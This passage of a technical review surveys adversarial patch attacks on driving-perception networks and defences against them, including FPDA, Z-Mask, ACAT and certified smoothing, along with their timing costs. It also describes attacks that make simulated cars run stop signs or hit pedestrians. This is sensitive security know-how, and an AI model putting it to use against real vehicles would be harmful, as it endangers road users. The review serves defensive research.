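These tests use artificial corruption because researchers can apply it to images that already have labels. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared it with ACDC, a set of labelled street photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. They ran the same Cityscapes-trained models on both sets of images and measured the correlation between the scores. A correlation of 1 means the scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

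| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | ACDC overall | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

The average works reasonably well for choosing between models. Artificial fog and darkness are poor guides to performance in the real conditions, and artificial frost predicts performance in real fog better than artificial fog does. Agnihotri and colleagues accept that these correlations are weak. SemSegBench, from the same group, is less careful and treats even the weak correlations as an argument against collecting real images. A car maker would still need real photographs of fog and night driving.

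### Quantised and pruned networks

Designers can also speed up a finished network by compressing it. Pruning removes weights, channels or whole layers. Quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits, for example 8 instead of 32, which suits the small computers in cars.

Quantisation can make attacks look weaker than they are. Suppose a network rounds every value to the nearest 0.1. Moving an input from 0.42 to 0.43 changes nothing, so the gradient is zero and the attacker can't use it to tell which way to change the input. But moving the input from 0.44 to 0.46 changes the rounded value from 0.4 to 0.5, five times the original change. Rounding can therefore remove small disturbances and enlarge bigger ones.

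Findings on image classifiers are consistent with this. *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices* (2024) cites one study in which quantisation caused gradient masking, and another in which quantised networks were more robust to small perturbations but less robust to large ones. *HYDRA* (2020) avoids gradient masking by testing quantised networks without using their gradients. It either generates perturbations on the full-precision network and applies them to the quantised one, or uses an attack that needs only the quantised network's outputs.

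The results for pruning are mixed. *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that pruned classifiers resisted several attacks better than the originals, but its standard test was a single-step attack. In *HYDRA*, removing 99% of the weights from an attack-resistant classifier lowered its clean accuracy from 82.7% to 73.1%, with both versions quantised to 12 bits. Its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 49.4% under one gradient-free attack and from 64.1% to 52.4% under another. The pruned network kept a slightly smaller share of its clean accuracy under attack, though few designers would prune that heavily.

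All of these tests used classifiers. *RobustMQ* (2023) describes the robustness of quantised networks as relatively underexplored. Published attacks on quantised or pruned segmentation networks are hard to find, and it is unclear whether anyone has tried a patch on one. This matters because the patch experiments used full-precision weights, while a car may well run a compressed copy. A useful first test would make a patch on the original network, try it on the 8-bit version, and then optimise a new patch for that version. If the first patch failed but the second worked, quantisation would protect only against patches made with the original weights.

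### Why patches are different

These results may not apply to patches, and PSPNet is the clearest evidence. On ADE20K, more accurate models did better under ℓ₂ noise, but in the Pisa tests, PSPNet was the most accurate network on clean images and patches harmed it most.

Whole-image noise can change a pedestrian's own pixels, while a patch beside the road can affect the pedestrian's segmentation only through the context module, and must use the same pattern in every image. A patch also far exceeds both limits on noise. If a patch of 200 by 200 pixels changes every colour value it covers by 60 levels, its ℓ₂ size is about 20,800, more than 300 times the benchmark's limit. A network could withstand noise spread thinly over the image and still fail when one small area produces very large activations. A network that scores zero under ℓ∞ noise may also be little affected by a patch, since most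 of the image is unchanged.

SemSegBench could be extended to test whether accuracy and size still correlate with robustness when the attacker controls only a small part of the view. It already includes PSPNet and SegFormer, and the software library it builds on also offers ICNet, BiSeNet and PIDNet. The test would run several patch attacks on all five, with random patches for comparison.

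## Defences and the time they take

No network tested so far withstands every attack, so a manufacturer may want to add a defence. In a real-time system, the network and the defence must together finish within the 33 milliseconds available for each frame. At their published speeds, PIDNet-S leaves about 22 milliseconds for the defence and PIDNet-L leaves about one.

The defences that need the least computation only warn that a frame may contain a patch. Masking defences also cover the patch so that the network can label the rest of the scene. Certified defences prove that no patch up to a stated size can change particular labels without being detected. Adversarial training changes the network's weights without changing its speed.

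### Detecting large activations

Rossolini and colleagues used the large activations that harmful patches cause to build a warning system, the Fast Patch Detection Algorithm (FPDA), which monitors one layer while the network runs. They chose the first layer that merges the network's branches, because an attacker might otherwise work through a branch that the detector ignores. For each frame, FPDA does the following:

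1. At each position in the feature map, take the largest absolute activation across all channels.
2. Subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, both measured on 1,000 clean images.
3. Keep only the values above a threshold θ, which 99.9% of values in clean images stay below.
4. Add up the values that remain.
5. Raise a flag if the sum exceeds a second threshold, ϱ.

The group set ϱ using another 1,000 clean images and the same images with patches. Here is a layer with nine positions and two channels, where clean images have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1:

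```
Channel 1     Channel 2     Largest      Normalised
1  3  1       2 -1  2       2  3  2       0  1  0
2  9  2       1 -3 -8       2  9  8       0  7  6
1  1  2       1 -2  1       1  2  2      -1  0  0
```

With θ = 3, only the 7 and the 6 count, so the score is 13. If ϱ is 10, FPDA flags the frame. A clean image with a single strong feature of 9 would score 7 and pass. A patch that kept every activation at 5 or below would score 0 and also pass.

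FPDA's first step saves most of the time. In a layer with 64 by 128 positions and 128 channels, it reduces about a million values to 8,192. HyperNeuron, the earlier detector that FPDA builds on, processes all the original values and adds 20% to ICNet's running time and 50% to BiSeNet's. At the speeds the Surrey group measured for these networks, that would be roughly 2 milliseconds for ICNet and 7 for BiSeNet. Rossolini and colleagues describe FPDA's added time as negligible and its detection performance as similar to HyperNeuron's.

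On BiSeNet, FPDA could separate every clean validation image from every patched one, for all three patch sizes used in the Pisa experiments. These patches were easy to detect, though, because their makers had not tried to hide them.

### Patches that avoid detection

An attacker who knows about FPDA can look for a patch that causes errors while keeping activations small. To simulate this, Rossolini and colleagues moved the patch at each step in the direction

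β × ∇L_adv / ‖∇L_adv‖ − (1 − β) × ∇L_act / ‖∇L_act‖

where L_adv is the usual adversarial loss and L_act is the sum of the squared normalised activations. With β = 1 this is an ordinary attack, and with β = 0 the patch only tries to stay hidden. (One sentence in the paper gives β the opposite meaning, but the formula and the results agree with each other.)

The experiment on ICNet used patches made with 11 values of β, with ϱ set to the best value for β = 0.8. FPDA reliably detected only the patches with β of 0.8 or more and raised no false alarms on the clean images. Patches with a low β went undetected but did little more harm than random ones. Results for BiSeNet and DDRNet were similar.

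An attacker therefore has to give up some damage to stay hidden, so the defence offers real protection. The main concern is patches just below the threshold, which escape detection and still do some harm. A stronger search, such as the Surrey group's generator, might also find patches that do more damage with the same activations.

### Detecting the printed poster

The group also ran FPDA on five frames from the outdoor trial with ICNet. A printed patch causes smaller activations than a digital one, so they lowered ϱ until FPDA wrongly flagged 1% of the clean Cityscapes images. At 30 frames a second, that rate would give a false alarm about every three seconds on average. In a real video the false alarms would probably come in clusters, because successive frames look alike, but a car still could not brake for each one.

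FPDA flagged the last two frames, 22 and 24, when the car was closest to the poster. When Rossolini and colleagues painted the poster white in those frames, the score fell well below the threshold, so the high scores came mainly from the poster. FPDA missed frames 14, 15 and 18. The poster had less effect in these, but frame 18 still had several visibly affected areas, and they acknowledge it as a failure. Five frames from one approach to one poster are far too few to estimate how often FPDA would work on the road.

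### Covering the patch

Flagging an attack doesn't correct the label map. *Defending From Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks Through Internal Over-Activation Analysis* (Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues, 2022) presents Z-Mask, which also finds the patch and blacks it out.

Z-Mask compares activations at two depths of the network. Early layers locate unusual regions precisely but also react to harmless objects, while deep layers are better at distinguishing a patch from a harmless object but locate it only roughly. Z-Mask normalises the activations and averages them over smaller and smaller windows, which removes isolated spikes and leaves connected regions. It then uses the deep map to filter the early one. For example, if a colourful sign scores 0.9 in the early map and 0.1 in the deep one, while a patch scores 0.8 and 0.9, multiplying the scores gives 0.09 for the sign and 0.72 for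 the patch, so only the patch stands out.

Two soft thresholds with eight learned parameters turn the result into a mask. If the average activation inside the mask is high enough, the network processes the image again with the masked pixels set to zero.

The table gives mIoU on Cityscapes, measured outside the patch, for patches of 300 by 600 pixels. MaskNet is a second network trained to find patches, and Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS) filters out fine, high-contrast detail.

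| Network | Defence | No patch | Random patch | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDRNet | none | 0.778 | 0.761 | 0.532 |
| | LGS | 0.777 | 0.769 | 0.642 |
| | MaskNet | 0.739 | 0.710 | 0.689 |
| | Z-Mask | 0.778 | 0.731 | 0.691 |
| BiSeNet | none | 0.687 | 0.653 | 0.220 |
| | LGS | 0.685 | 0.668 | 0.320 |
| | MaskNet | 0.622 | 0.569 | 0.535 |
| | Z-Mask | 0.684 | 0.650 | 0.621 |
| ICNet | none | 0.785 | 0.746 | 0.430 |
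| | LGS | 0.782 | 0.764 | 0.528 |
| | MaskNet | 0.783 | 0.736 | 0.725 |
| | Z-Mask | 0.785 | 0.768 | 0.747 |

Z-Mask raises accuracy under attack from 34% to 95% of the undefended random-patch score for BiSeNet, from 58% to 100% for ICNet and from 70% to 91% for DDRNet. It barely lowers accuracy on clean images, whereas MaskNet lowers it by four points for DDRNet and more than six for BiSeNet. However, Z-Mask lowers DDRNet's score by three points when the patch is random and harmless, so an ordinary poster could make the label map slightly worse.

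Rossolini and colleagues also tested two attacks designed to defeat Z-Mask, one by making the mask wrong and the other by keeping the detection score below its threshold. Neither lowered DDRNet's mIoU more than the ordinary patch had. The patches that Z-Mask failed to detect did no noticeable harm.

This is encouraging, but the attacks could have been stronger. Their adversarial term measures errors on the unmasked image, but the car would use the output for the masked image. A more thorough attacker would optimise the patch against the whole process, including the second pass.

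### What a second pass costs

Z-Mask adds little time when it detects no patch. When it detects one, processing the frame takes about twice as long, because the network has to start again with the masked image.

Two passes fit into 33 milliseconds only if the network alone runs at 60 frames a second or more. At the published speeds, DDRNet-23-slim and PIDNet-S are fast enough, but ICNet, DDRNet-23, PIDNet-M and PIDNet-L aren't. DDRNet-23 would drop from 37 frames a second to about 19. Such a network would lose the speed it was chosen for when an attack may be in view. An attacker might also use a poster just to trigger the second pass and slow the car's perception.

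Very fast networks can use their spare speed to run the defence and become more robust, at least against these patches. BiSeNet with the Xception39 backbone would still run at more than 50 frames a second with two passes. With Z-Mask, its mIoU under attack is 0.621, well above the 0.532 of undefended DDRNet.

### Following the patch from frame to frame

The same poster appears in many successive frames from a car's camera, so a defence doesn't have to search each frame from scratch. Rossolini, Biondi and Buttazzo (2023) use this repetition in Adversarial-Channel Attention Tracing (ACAT), a method described in *Attention-Based Real-Time Defenses for Physical Adversarial Attacks in Vision Applications*.

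Z-Mask finds the patch in the first attacked frame. ACAT then checks which channels of an early layer respond more strongly inside the patch than outside it. Suppose three channels have average activations of 5, 1 and 2 inside the patch, and 1, 1 and 3 outside it. The differences are 4, 0 and −1. ACAT sets negative values to zero and scales the rest to lie between 0 and 1, which gives weights of 1, 0 and 0. In the next frame, it adds up the channels using these weights, finds the patch where the total is high, and blanks out that part of the layer. The network then continues from that layer without starting again.

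Only the first attacked frame needs two passes, and a single late frame is much easier to accept than a lasting drop in frame rate. Later frames need only one pass until the mask becomes very small, for instance because the car has passed the poster. Z-Mask then takes over again. In the group's timings, ACAT took about as long as LGS, which only filters the image before a single pass.

Using the early layer also makes the mask more accurate. In DDRNet, masks from the second block had an intersection over union of about 86% with the true patch, compared with about 50% for masks from the fifth block. Without the weights, the overlap was close to zero in DDRNet and no more than 16% in BiSeNet.

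These tests used three Cityscapes videos with a digital patch that moved and changed size smoothly. ACAT started from a perfect mask, an advantage it wouldn't have on the road. The videos had no labels, so Rossolini and colleagues measured how well ACAT found the patch but not how well it protected the segmentation. They tested patches optimised to keep their activations low, but no attack designed against the channel weights.

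Some defences for other tasks also rely on consistency. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) describes ADAV, which looks for sudden inconsistencies over time. When it finds one, it traces the change back through the network to the pixels responsible and paints them a neutral colour. In *PhySense*, Yu, Li and colleagues propose checking an autonomous system's classifications for consistency in several ways. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compares patch defences on a large shared dataset. An object detector can recover a missing car by finding a single box, so a defence that works for detection doesn't guarantee a correct label map in segmentation.

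### Defences against simulated billboards

The detectors did worse in the simulator than on Cityscapes. In the doctoral thesis *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Rossolini (2025) tested them in the ten CARLA-GEAR situations. The measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a random patched image gets a higher detection score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In five of the ten situations, every detector reached at least 0.95 on both networks. The table shows the other five, with DDRNet first and BiSeNet second.

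| Situation | FPDA | HyperNeuron | Z-Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billboard 3 | 0.86 / 0.92 | 0.95 / 0.87 | 0.98 / 0.90 |
| Billboard 7 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.60 |
| Billboard 8 | 0.87 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.97 |
| Billboard 9 | 0.62 / 1.00 | 0.61 / 1.00 | 0.68 / 0.65 |
| Truck | 0.87 / 0.72 | 0.86 / 0.77 | 0.87 / 0.68 |

FPDA does about as well as the slower HyperNeuron here too. Some of the patches the detectors missed were harmless to DDRNet, which lost about one point to the ninth billboard and nothing to the truck. But BiSeNet lost 4.5 points to the truck, which no detector found reliably, and about seven points to each of the two billboards that Z-Mask mostly missed. These losses are relative to the scene without a patch, so the optimisation may not account for all of them. Still, they weaken the claim that a patch has to be harmless to go unnoticed, especially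 since these patches were not designed to avoid detection.

Masking also helps less in the simulator. Rossolini and colleagues tested it on the nine situations with billboards. The next table shows their average results in mIoU points gained or lost relative to the scene without an attack.

| Defence | BiSeNet | DDRNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | −6.1 | −3.2 |
| LGS | −5.4 | −3.3 |
| Z-Mask | −3.9 | −2.7 |
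| ACAT, started by Z-Mask | −3.6 | −1.7 |
| ACAT, started by a perfect mask | −2.0 | −0.7 |

When Z-Mask supplies the first mask, ACAT removes a little under half of the loss on both networks. With a perfect first mask, it would remove about two thirds or more, so much of the remaining damage comes from Z-Mask's errors. In the eighth situation, a poor first mask raised BiSeNet's loss from 2.9 points to 5.9. These images came from random viewpoints, so they didn't test ACAT during a continuous approach.

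The two publications disagree about Z-Mask on DDRNet. Without a defence, DDRNet loses 12.7 points to the seventh billboard. The ACAT paper reports that Z-Mask cuts this loss to 3.6, while Rossolini's thesis reports no change. With the thesis figures, DDRNet's average loss under Z-Mask is 3.5 points, slightly more than with no defence. Z-Mask's detection score separated patched from clean images perfectly in that situation, so the likely cause is a badly set threshold. A car maker would face the same difficulty, because the right threshold may differ from street to street.

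### Guaranteed protection

All of these defences could fail against a patch that nobody has tried yet. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) presents demasked smoothing, a method whose guarantees cover every possible patch up to a chosen size. It works with any segmentation network without retraining.

The stronger version, certified recovery, preserves the correct label. It divides the image into columns as wide as the largest expected patch and makes five copies. Each copy shows every fifth column and hides the rest. An inpainting network fills in the hidden parts, the segmentation network labels all five copies, and a vote across the copies sets the label of each pixel.

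A patch can overlap at most two neighbouring columns, and each column is visible in only one copy, so the patch can affect at most two copies. If a pixel gets the same label in all five copies of the clean image, that label keeps at least three of the five votes when the patch is present, and still wins. In general, if a patch can affect T copies, the method needs at least 2T + 1 copies.

Certified detection gives a weaker guarantee. The network labels the full image and several copies of it, each with one vertical strip hidden. The strips overlap so that at least one of them completely covers any possible patch. The car uses the label map from the full image and raises an alert at every pixel where a copy's label differs. If a pixel has no alert in the clean image, a patch cannot change its label without triggering one.

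Yatsura and colleagues tested both versions on ADE20K:

| Guarantee | Patch size | Network | mIoU without attack | Pixels certified and correct | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1% | BEiT-B | 53.1% | 63.6% | 20.0% |
| Detection | 1% | PSPNet | 44.4% | 60.6% | 20.1% |
| Recovery | 0.5% | BEiT-B | 24.9% | 46.2% | none possible |
| Recovery | 0.5% | PSPNet | 19.2% | 44.9% | none possible |

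Recovery more than halves the mIoU of both networks, because each copy shows only a fifth of the scene. Detection leaves the label map unchanged, but even without a patch it raises an alert at a fifth of the correctly labelled pixels, so a car could not treat every alert as an attack.

The certified pixels also belong mostly to large objects. With BEiT-B, certified recovery guarantees an average of 41% of each class's pixels for large classes such as road and sky, but 13% across all classes. Yatsura and colleagues note that small objects are hard to protect with any method because a patch can cover them.

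The guarantees hold only for a single patch within the size limit. Two posters in different parts of the view could affect four of the five copies and change the result of the vote. A simulated billboard of the size used in Pisa covers 3.5% of the image from 20 metres, seven times the area in the recovery test.

The method is currently too slow to use in a car. On five V100 graphics cards running in parallel, processing the 2,000 validation images with BEiT-B took about 1.2 hours for recovery and 2 hours for detection. That is 2.2 and 3.6 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h would travel 30 and 50 metres.

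A faster segmentation network would help but not enough. With PIDNet-S, the five passes for recovery would take about 54 milliseconds. Detecting patches up to 200 pixels wide in a Cityscapes image would require eleven passes, one for the ordinary image and one for each of ten copies with strips 400 pixels wide, which would take about 118 milliseconds. Neither figure includes the time for inpainting. The copies don't depend on one another, so several processors could share the work, but the car would have to carry those processors.

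### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training makes training longer but doesn't slow the finished network, which has the same layers as before. For each batch of training images, the designer first attacks the current network and then adjusts its weights so that it labels the attacked images correctly. Each step of the attack needs a forward and backward pass through the network, so training with a three-step attack takes roughly four times as long as usual.

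A more efficient attack reduces the time adversarial training takes. *SegPGD* (2022) reports that its attack, one of the three in SemSegBench, is more effective and faster than PGD, and that training with it significantly improves robustness. It adds that such training could still be made much more effective and efficient. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* treats training time as a research problem.

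The gains may not hold against a different attack. Hardening had lowered the clean mIoU of the two PSPNets that Halmosi and Jelasity tested by three and six points, but gave them almost no protection against the strongest attack.

That training used faint noise across the whole image, which prepares a network poorly for an attack with a poster. Training on patches is harder because the network keeps changing while the designer optimises a patch for it. The Surrey group built its faster generator for this reason. Even a well-trained network would give no warning when a patch was in view, so a designer might still want to add a detector such as FPDA.

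### Time and protection compared

| Defence | Added time per frame | Protection measured | Real-time network tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperNeuron | 20% (ICNet) to 50% (BiSeNet) | Flags ordinary Cityscapes patches; misses some CARLA patches | Yes |
| FPDA | Negligible | Similar to HyperNeuron; flagged 2 of 5 outdoor frames | Yes |
| LGS | Small | Raises BiSeNet from 0.22 to 0.32 on Cityscapes; little help in CARLA | Yes |
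| MaskNet | A second network on every frame | Raises BiSeNet from 0.22 to 0.54, but costs six points on clean images | Yes |
| Z-Mask | Small, then about 100% while it detects a patch | Raises BiSeNet from 0.22 to 0.62 on Cityscapes; mixed results in CARLA | Yes |
| ACAT with Z-Mask | About 100% on the first attacked frame, then small | Removes a little under half of the loss in CARLA | Yes |
| Demasked smoothing, detection | About ten extra passes plus inpainting | Certifies about 60% of pixels against a 1% patch | No |
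| Demasked smoothing, recovery | At least four extra passes plus inpainting | Certifies about 45% of pixels against a 0.5% patch; more than halves clean mIoU | No |
| Adversarial training on whole-image noise | None | Hardened PSPNets below 1% mIoU under the strongest noise attack | No |

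## From wrong pixels to wrong driving

The experiments so far measure errors only in the label map. A wrong label matters on the road only if it changes what the car does, and many wrong labels do not.

### Where the wrong pixels fall

The CARLA camera described earlier produces images of 1024 by 2048 pixels. A lane 3.5 metres wide spans about 180 pixels at a distance of 20 metres, so a strip 12 pixels high across the lane contains 2,160 pixels, or 0.1% of the image. If a network labels this strip as wall, the car may brake for an obstacle that isn't there, whereas labelling the same number of pixels on an office block as wall doesn't change how the car drives.

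The two errors lower the mIoU by almost the same amount, and the harmless error on the office block lowers it slightly more than the dangerous one on the road. Suppose the image has 700,000 road pixels and 450,000 building pixels, and the network gets everything else right. The error on the road lowers the IoU for road by 0.3 points, while the error on the office block lowers the IoU for building by 0.5 points. The IoU for wall falls by the same amount in both cases.

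Cheng, Knoll and Liao (2021), in *Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, propose a score that depends on where the errors are and how tightly they cluster. It works in three steps:

1. Ignore errors outside a region that matters for driving, such as the car's planned path.
2. Ignore errors on the border of an object if the wrong label is the one from the other side of the border. The planner's safety margin should cover these.
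3. Slide a square window over the image and call the image unsafe if the share of wrong pixels in any window exceeds a threshold.

A window of 5 by 5 pixels with 8 wrong ones has an error density of 0.32, so it fails if the threshold is 0.2. Geometry determines the smallest window size. With the camera in Cheng and colleagues' example, one pixel covers about 0.9 centimetres at 50 metres, so a single wrong pixel can't hide a person. Larger windows need checking too, because errors can be denser in a large window than in any small one. After a preliminary test on Cityscapes, they conclude that a network can be safe to use without labelling every pixel correctly.

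The kind of mistake matters as well as where it occurs. *IDD-AW* (2023), a dataset of Indian street scenes in bad weather, comes with a metric called "Safe mIoU" that penalises dangerous confusions between classes. On the example images, Safe mIoU is more than 20% below ordinary mIoU.

A more direct approach is to test the planner itself. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) inserts a hypothetical object at one place after another and checks whether the planned action changes. It then processes only the sensitive places at high resolution. On three driving datasets, this used about a quarter of the pixels and gave the same action as processing the whole frame at high resolution in about 98% of frames. Most of the image could apparently lose detail without affecting the drive. An attacker with access to the planner could use the same procedure to find the places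 where an error would do harm.

Errors in those places can be serious even without an attacker. *EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll et al., 2024) trained a model to imitate the mistakes of modern object detectors and fed its output to a planner. These realistic errors raised the planner's collision rate by up to 85%.

### Through the rest of the system

Autoware, an open-source driving system, is documented in enough detail to trace a wrong label through it step by step. According to its *Perception component reference implementation design*, which describes version 2.0.0, the default set-up finds objects with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Camera segmentation is used only in an optional filter, in set-ups that combine cameras with lidar.

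Suppose that filter is on, and a poster makes the network label a pedestrian as building.

1. The filter projects each lidar point onto the camera's label map. As Autoware's *segmentation_pointcloud_fusion* explains, it can remove points that land on classes such as road, sidewalk, building, vegetation or sky. The points on the pedestrian disappear.
2. The next step groups the remaining points into objects. This branch now has no pedestrian.
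3. A tracker combines up to 12 streams of detections and follows each object over time. A separate lidar detector, which never used the label map, still reports the pedestrian.
4. A prediction step estimates where each tracked object will go, using lanes from a stored map.
5. The planner receives the predicted objects. It also receives the raw obstacle points, which the system passes on from a stage before the camera filter.

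The pedestrian therefore still reaches the planner through the lidar detector and the obstacle points. To hide the pedestrian, the attack would need the detector to fail at the same moment and the planner to ignore those points. This filter can't create a false obstacle, since it only deletes points. An attack that makes the model label road as sidewalk would have little effect on the prediction step, which takes its lanes from the map.

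Combining sensors doesn't always help, though. Autoware also offers PointPainting, which adds information from a camera detector to each lidar point before the main detector runs, so a camera error enters the detector that was supposed to provide the independent check. Another set-up uses six cameras and no lidar.

### Stop signs that a detector missed and a car did not

The main test of whether such failures affect driving comes from object detection. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) took published attacks that hide stop signs and measured whether a car would drive past the stop line.

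They printed full-size attacked signs, put them beside a real road, and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4. They divided this distance into nine ranges and measured the detection rate in each by running four detectors on at least 400 frames. Three were versions of YOLO, a fast detector, and the fourth was Faster R-CNN, a slower one. They then drove a simulated car towards a stop sign and randomly deleted detections of the sign to match the measured rates. The rest of the system was realistic, with a standard tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo software, and speed control from openpilot, an open driver-assistance system. The car drove at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h), ten times for each combination.

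The five attacks hid the sign in 5% to 71% of frames, averaged over the distance ranges. The car never crossed the stop line.

The tracker explains most of this. It keeps an object until the detector has missed it several times in a row (six times in Apollo's setting, for example). At 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to stop, so the tracker must still hold the sign at that distance. In one attack on YOLOv3, the detector missed the sign in only 9.6% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. If misses are independent, the chance that it misses the sign in six particular consecutive frames is less than one in a million.

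The attack success rates were also misleading. The 71% rate is for an attack on YOLOv2, which can't detect even a clean stop sign beyond 20 metres. When the published rates are averaged in the same way, YOLOv2 missed the clean sign 66% of the time, so the attack added only about five percentage points. From 10 to 20 metres, it detected the attacked sign slightly more often than the clean one. Segmentation tests use random patches to avoid this problem.

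### Attacking the distances that matter

Wang and colleagues then improved the attacks with two changes, which they call SysAdv. One matches the sign sizes used to optimise the attack to how often the car's camera sees each size. The sign's apparent size, s, is inversely proportional to its distance, as with the CARLA billboards, so for a car at constant speed the number of frames at each size falls with 1/s². The sign appears at 30 pixels four times as often as at 60. Earlier attacks had sampled all sizes equally.

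The other change limits training to distances where a missed detection can affect the outcome. The car can't stop in time for an object closer than the braking distance, and an object beyond the detector's range would go undetected even without an attack.

The table shows how often the detector missed the sign within the critical distances and how often the car then crossed the stop line. A dash marks a speed excluded from the comparison.

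| Detector | Attack | Missed at critical distances | Violations, 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | Original | 33% | 0% | – | – |
| | SysAdv | 85% | 100% | – | – |
| YOLOv3 | Original | 34% | 0% | 0% | – |
| | SysAdv | 66% | 40% | 100% | – |
| YOLOv5 | Original | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | SysAdv | 57% | 10% (with extra smoothing) | 80% | 100% |

On average, the violation rate rises from zero to about 70%. The tracker acts as a threshold, so doubling the miss rate at the right distances can turn a harmless attack into one that works every time. For YOLOv3 between 15 and 20 metres, the miss rate rose from 13% to 94%, which gives a 69% chance of six misses in a row.

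The original attack's zero violation rate also depends on the settings. Wang and colleagues tested three trackers and two braking rates with YOLOv5 at 35 mph. With gentle braking and a tracker that drops an object after five misses, the original attack caused violations in half of the runs. The third tracker drops an object only after 40 misses in a row, which takes two seconds at 20 frames a second, or 31 metres of road at 35 mph. SysAdv had a success rate of at least 90% in every setting.

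Attacks were more effective on pedestrians than on stop signs. The group tested an existing attack in which a person wears a T-shirt with an adversarial pattern. The simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs on average without any of the improvements, and in 82% with SysAdv. The paper's conclusion that earlier attacks "cannot achieve any system-level effects" therefore holds only for its main stop-sign test. The collision table gives no rate for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, so some of the crashes may be due to detector failures that the pattern didn't cause. This is most likely for YOLOv2, which had the highest collision rates.

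The simulation deleted each detection independently, but successive video frames look alike, so real misses probably come in runs. A tracker would then lose objects more often than the measured rates suggest. However, the car relied on its camera alone, and lidar could have detected the pedestrian. Wang and colleagues also had access to the detectors' weights, and they did not test a real car.

Comparable tests for segmentation are hard to find, and the results don't carry over directly. A tracker can keep a record of a pedestrian, but it doesn't follow the road surface as an object. How long an error in the road edge lasts depends on how the system combines label maps over time and whether it checks them against a map of the road. CARLA simulates the car as well as the camera, so the billboard experiments could be extended to measure braking and steering.

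### Lane keeping and cars on sale

Errors affect driving more easily when camera images directly control the steering. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) describes an attack on lane centring, the function that keeps a car in the middle of its lane. In simulation, a patterned road patch 5.4 metres wide and 70 metres long made the car drift to the left and hit a barrier or an oncoming truck. The car first steered correctly towards the centre of the lane and drifted only once the patch took effect.

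*End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021) tested a similar attack on openpilot in simulation at 72 km/h. The patch moved the car 0.8 to 1.2 metres sideways, enough to leave the lane. It also affected a planner that accounted for the network's uncertainty, but much less. These patches lie on the road in front of the car and fill far more of the relevant view than a poster would, so we can infer little from them about how easily a roadside poster could steer a car.

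For traffic signs, there are tests on real cars. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), mostly by the same group as the stop-sign study, tested published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial car models. The researchers had no access to the cars' networks, so they used patches made for public ones. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect, whereas the original papers had reported an average transfer rate of 52%. The other two worked every time, so the low average understates the risk for the affected cars.

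One reason seems to be that these cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it, however long that takes. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while an attack that makes a false sign appear has to succeed only once. If there are five such moments and each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success, the first attack works 3% of the time and the second works 97% of the time.

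The same reasoning might apply to a car that remembers labels. Memory would protect it against a poster that briefly hides a pedestrian, but could prolong the effect of a poster that creates a false wall across the lane.

### Planners that go from camera to trajectory

In some newer systems, a single network takes in camera images and outputs a path for the car, with no separate detector or label map for the planner to read. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four of these systems: DiffusionDrive and three versions of GTRS. Each turns the images into a bird's-eye map of features, scores a fixed set of candidate paths, and chooses the highest-scoring one. Such planners are also trained to label the bird's-eye map, but the chosen path doesn't depend on a separate segmentation output.

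The attack, called DERAIL, targets the path instead of any label. It rewards driving forward too fast, swerving and sudden braking. Bouzidi and colleagues pasted the patch onto the nearest vehicle ahead, at half the vehicle's height and width. They measured the damage with a driving score that falls to zero in any scene where the car causes a collision or leaves the road.

On one driving log, the patch succeeded against all four planners, lowering their scores by 10% to 26% and raising DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 17% to 33%. All the collision rates for this log are multiples of one twelfth, so it probably contains only 12 scenes, and 33% would be four collisions. An attack counts as a success if it lowers the log's score at all. By that measure, a random patch succeeded against two of the four planners, though it lowered one of their scores by only 0.01%.

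The results over many logs are more informative:

| Planner | Score lost | Collisions: clean / random / adversarial | Logs with a lower score: random / adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 13.4% | 1.3% / 2.2% / 13.6% | 45% / 69% |
| GTRS-DP | 2.9% | 9.3% / 9.2% / 10.7% | 55% / 61% |
| GTRS-Aug | 7.4% | 2.6% / 2.6% / 9.1% | 48% / 51% |
| GTRS-Dense | 3.3% | 0.7% / 0.7% / 2.9% | 42% / 52% |

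DiffusionDrive's collision rate rises about tenfold, but the effect on GTRS-Dense and GTRS-DP is small. For three of the four planners, a random patch lowers the score nearly as often as an adversarial one. The paper's "all logs" are half of the test set.

Even these figures probably overstate what one printed patch could do. The group made a new patch for each log, pasted it into stored images, and tested it on the same scenes used to make it. The planner chose one path per scene, and the benchmark simulated the car following that path without giving the planner new images. A real planner could replan several times along the way and correct a bad path, though the patch would still be in view.

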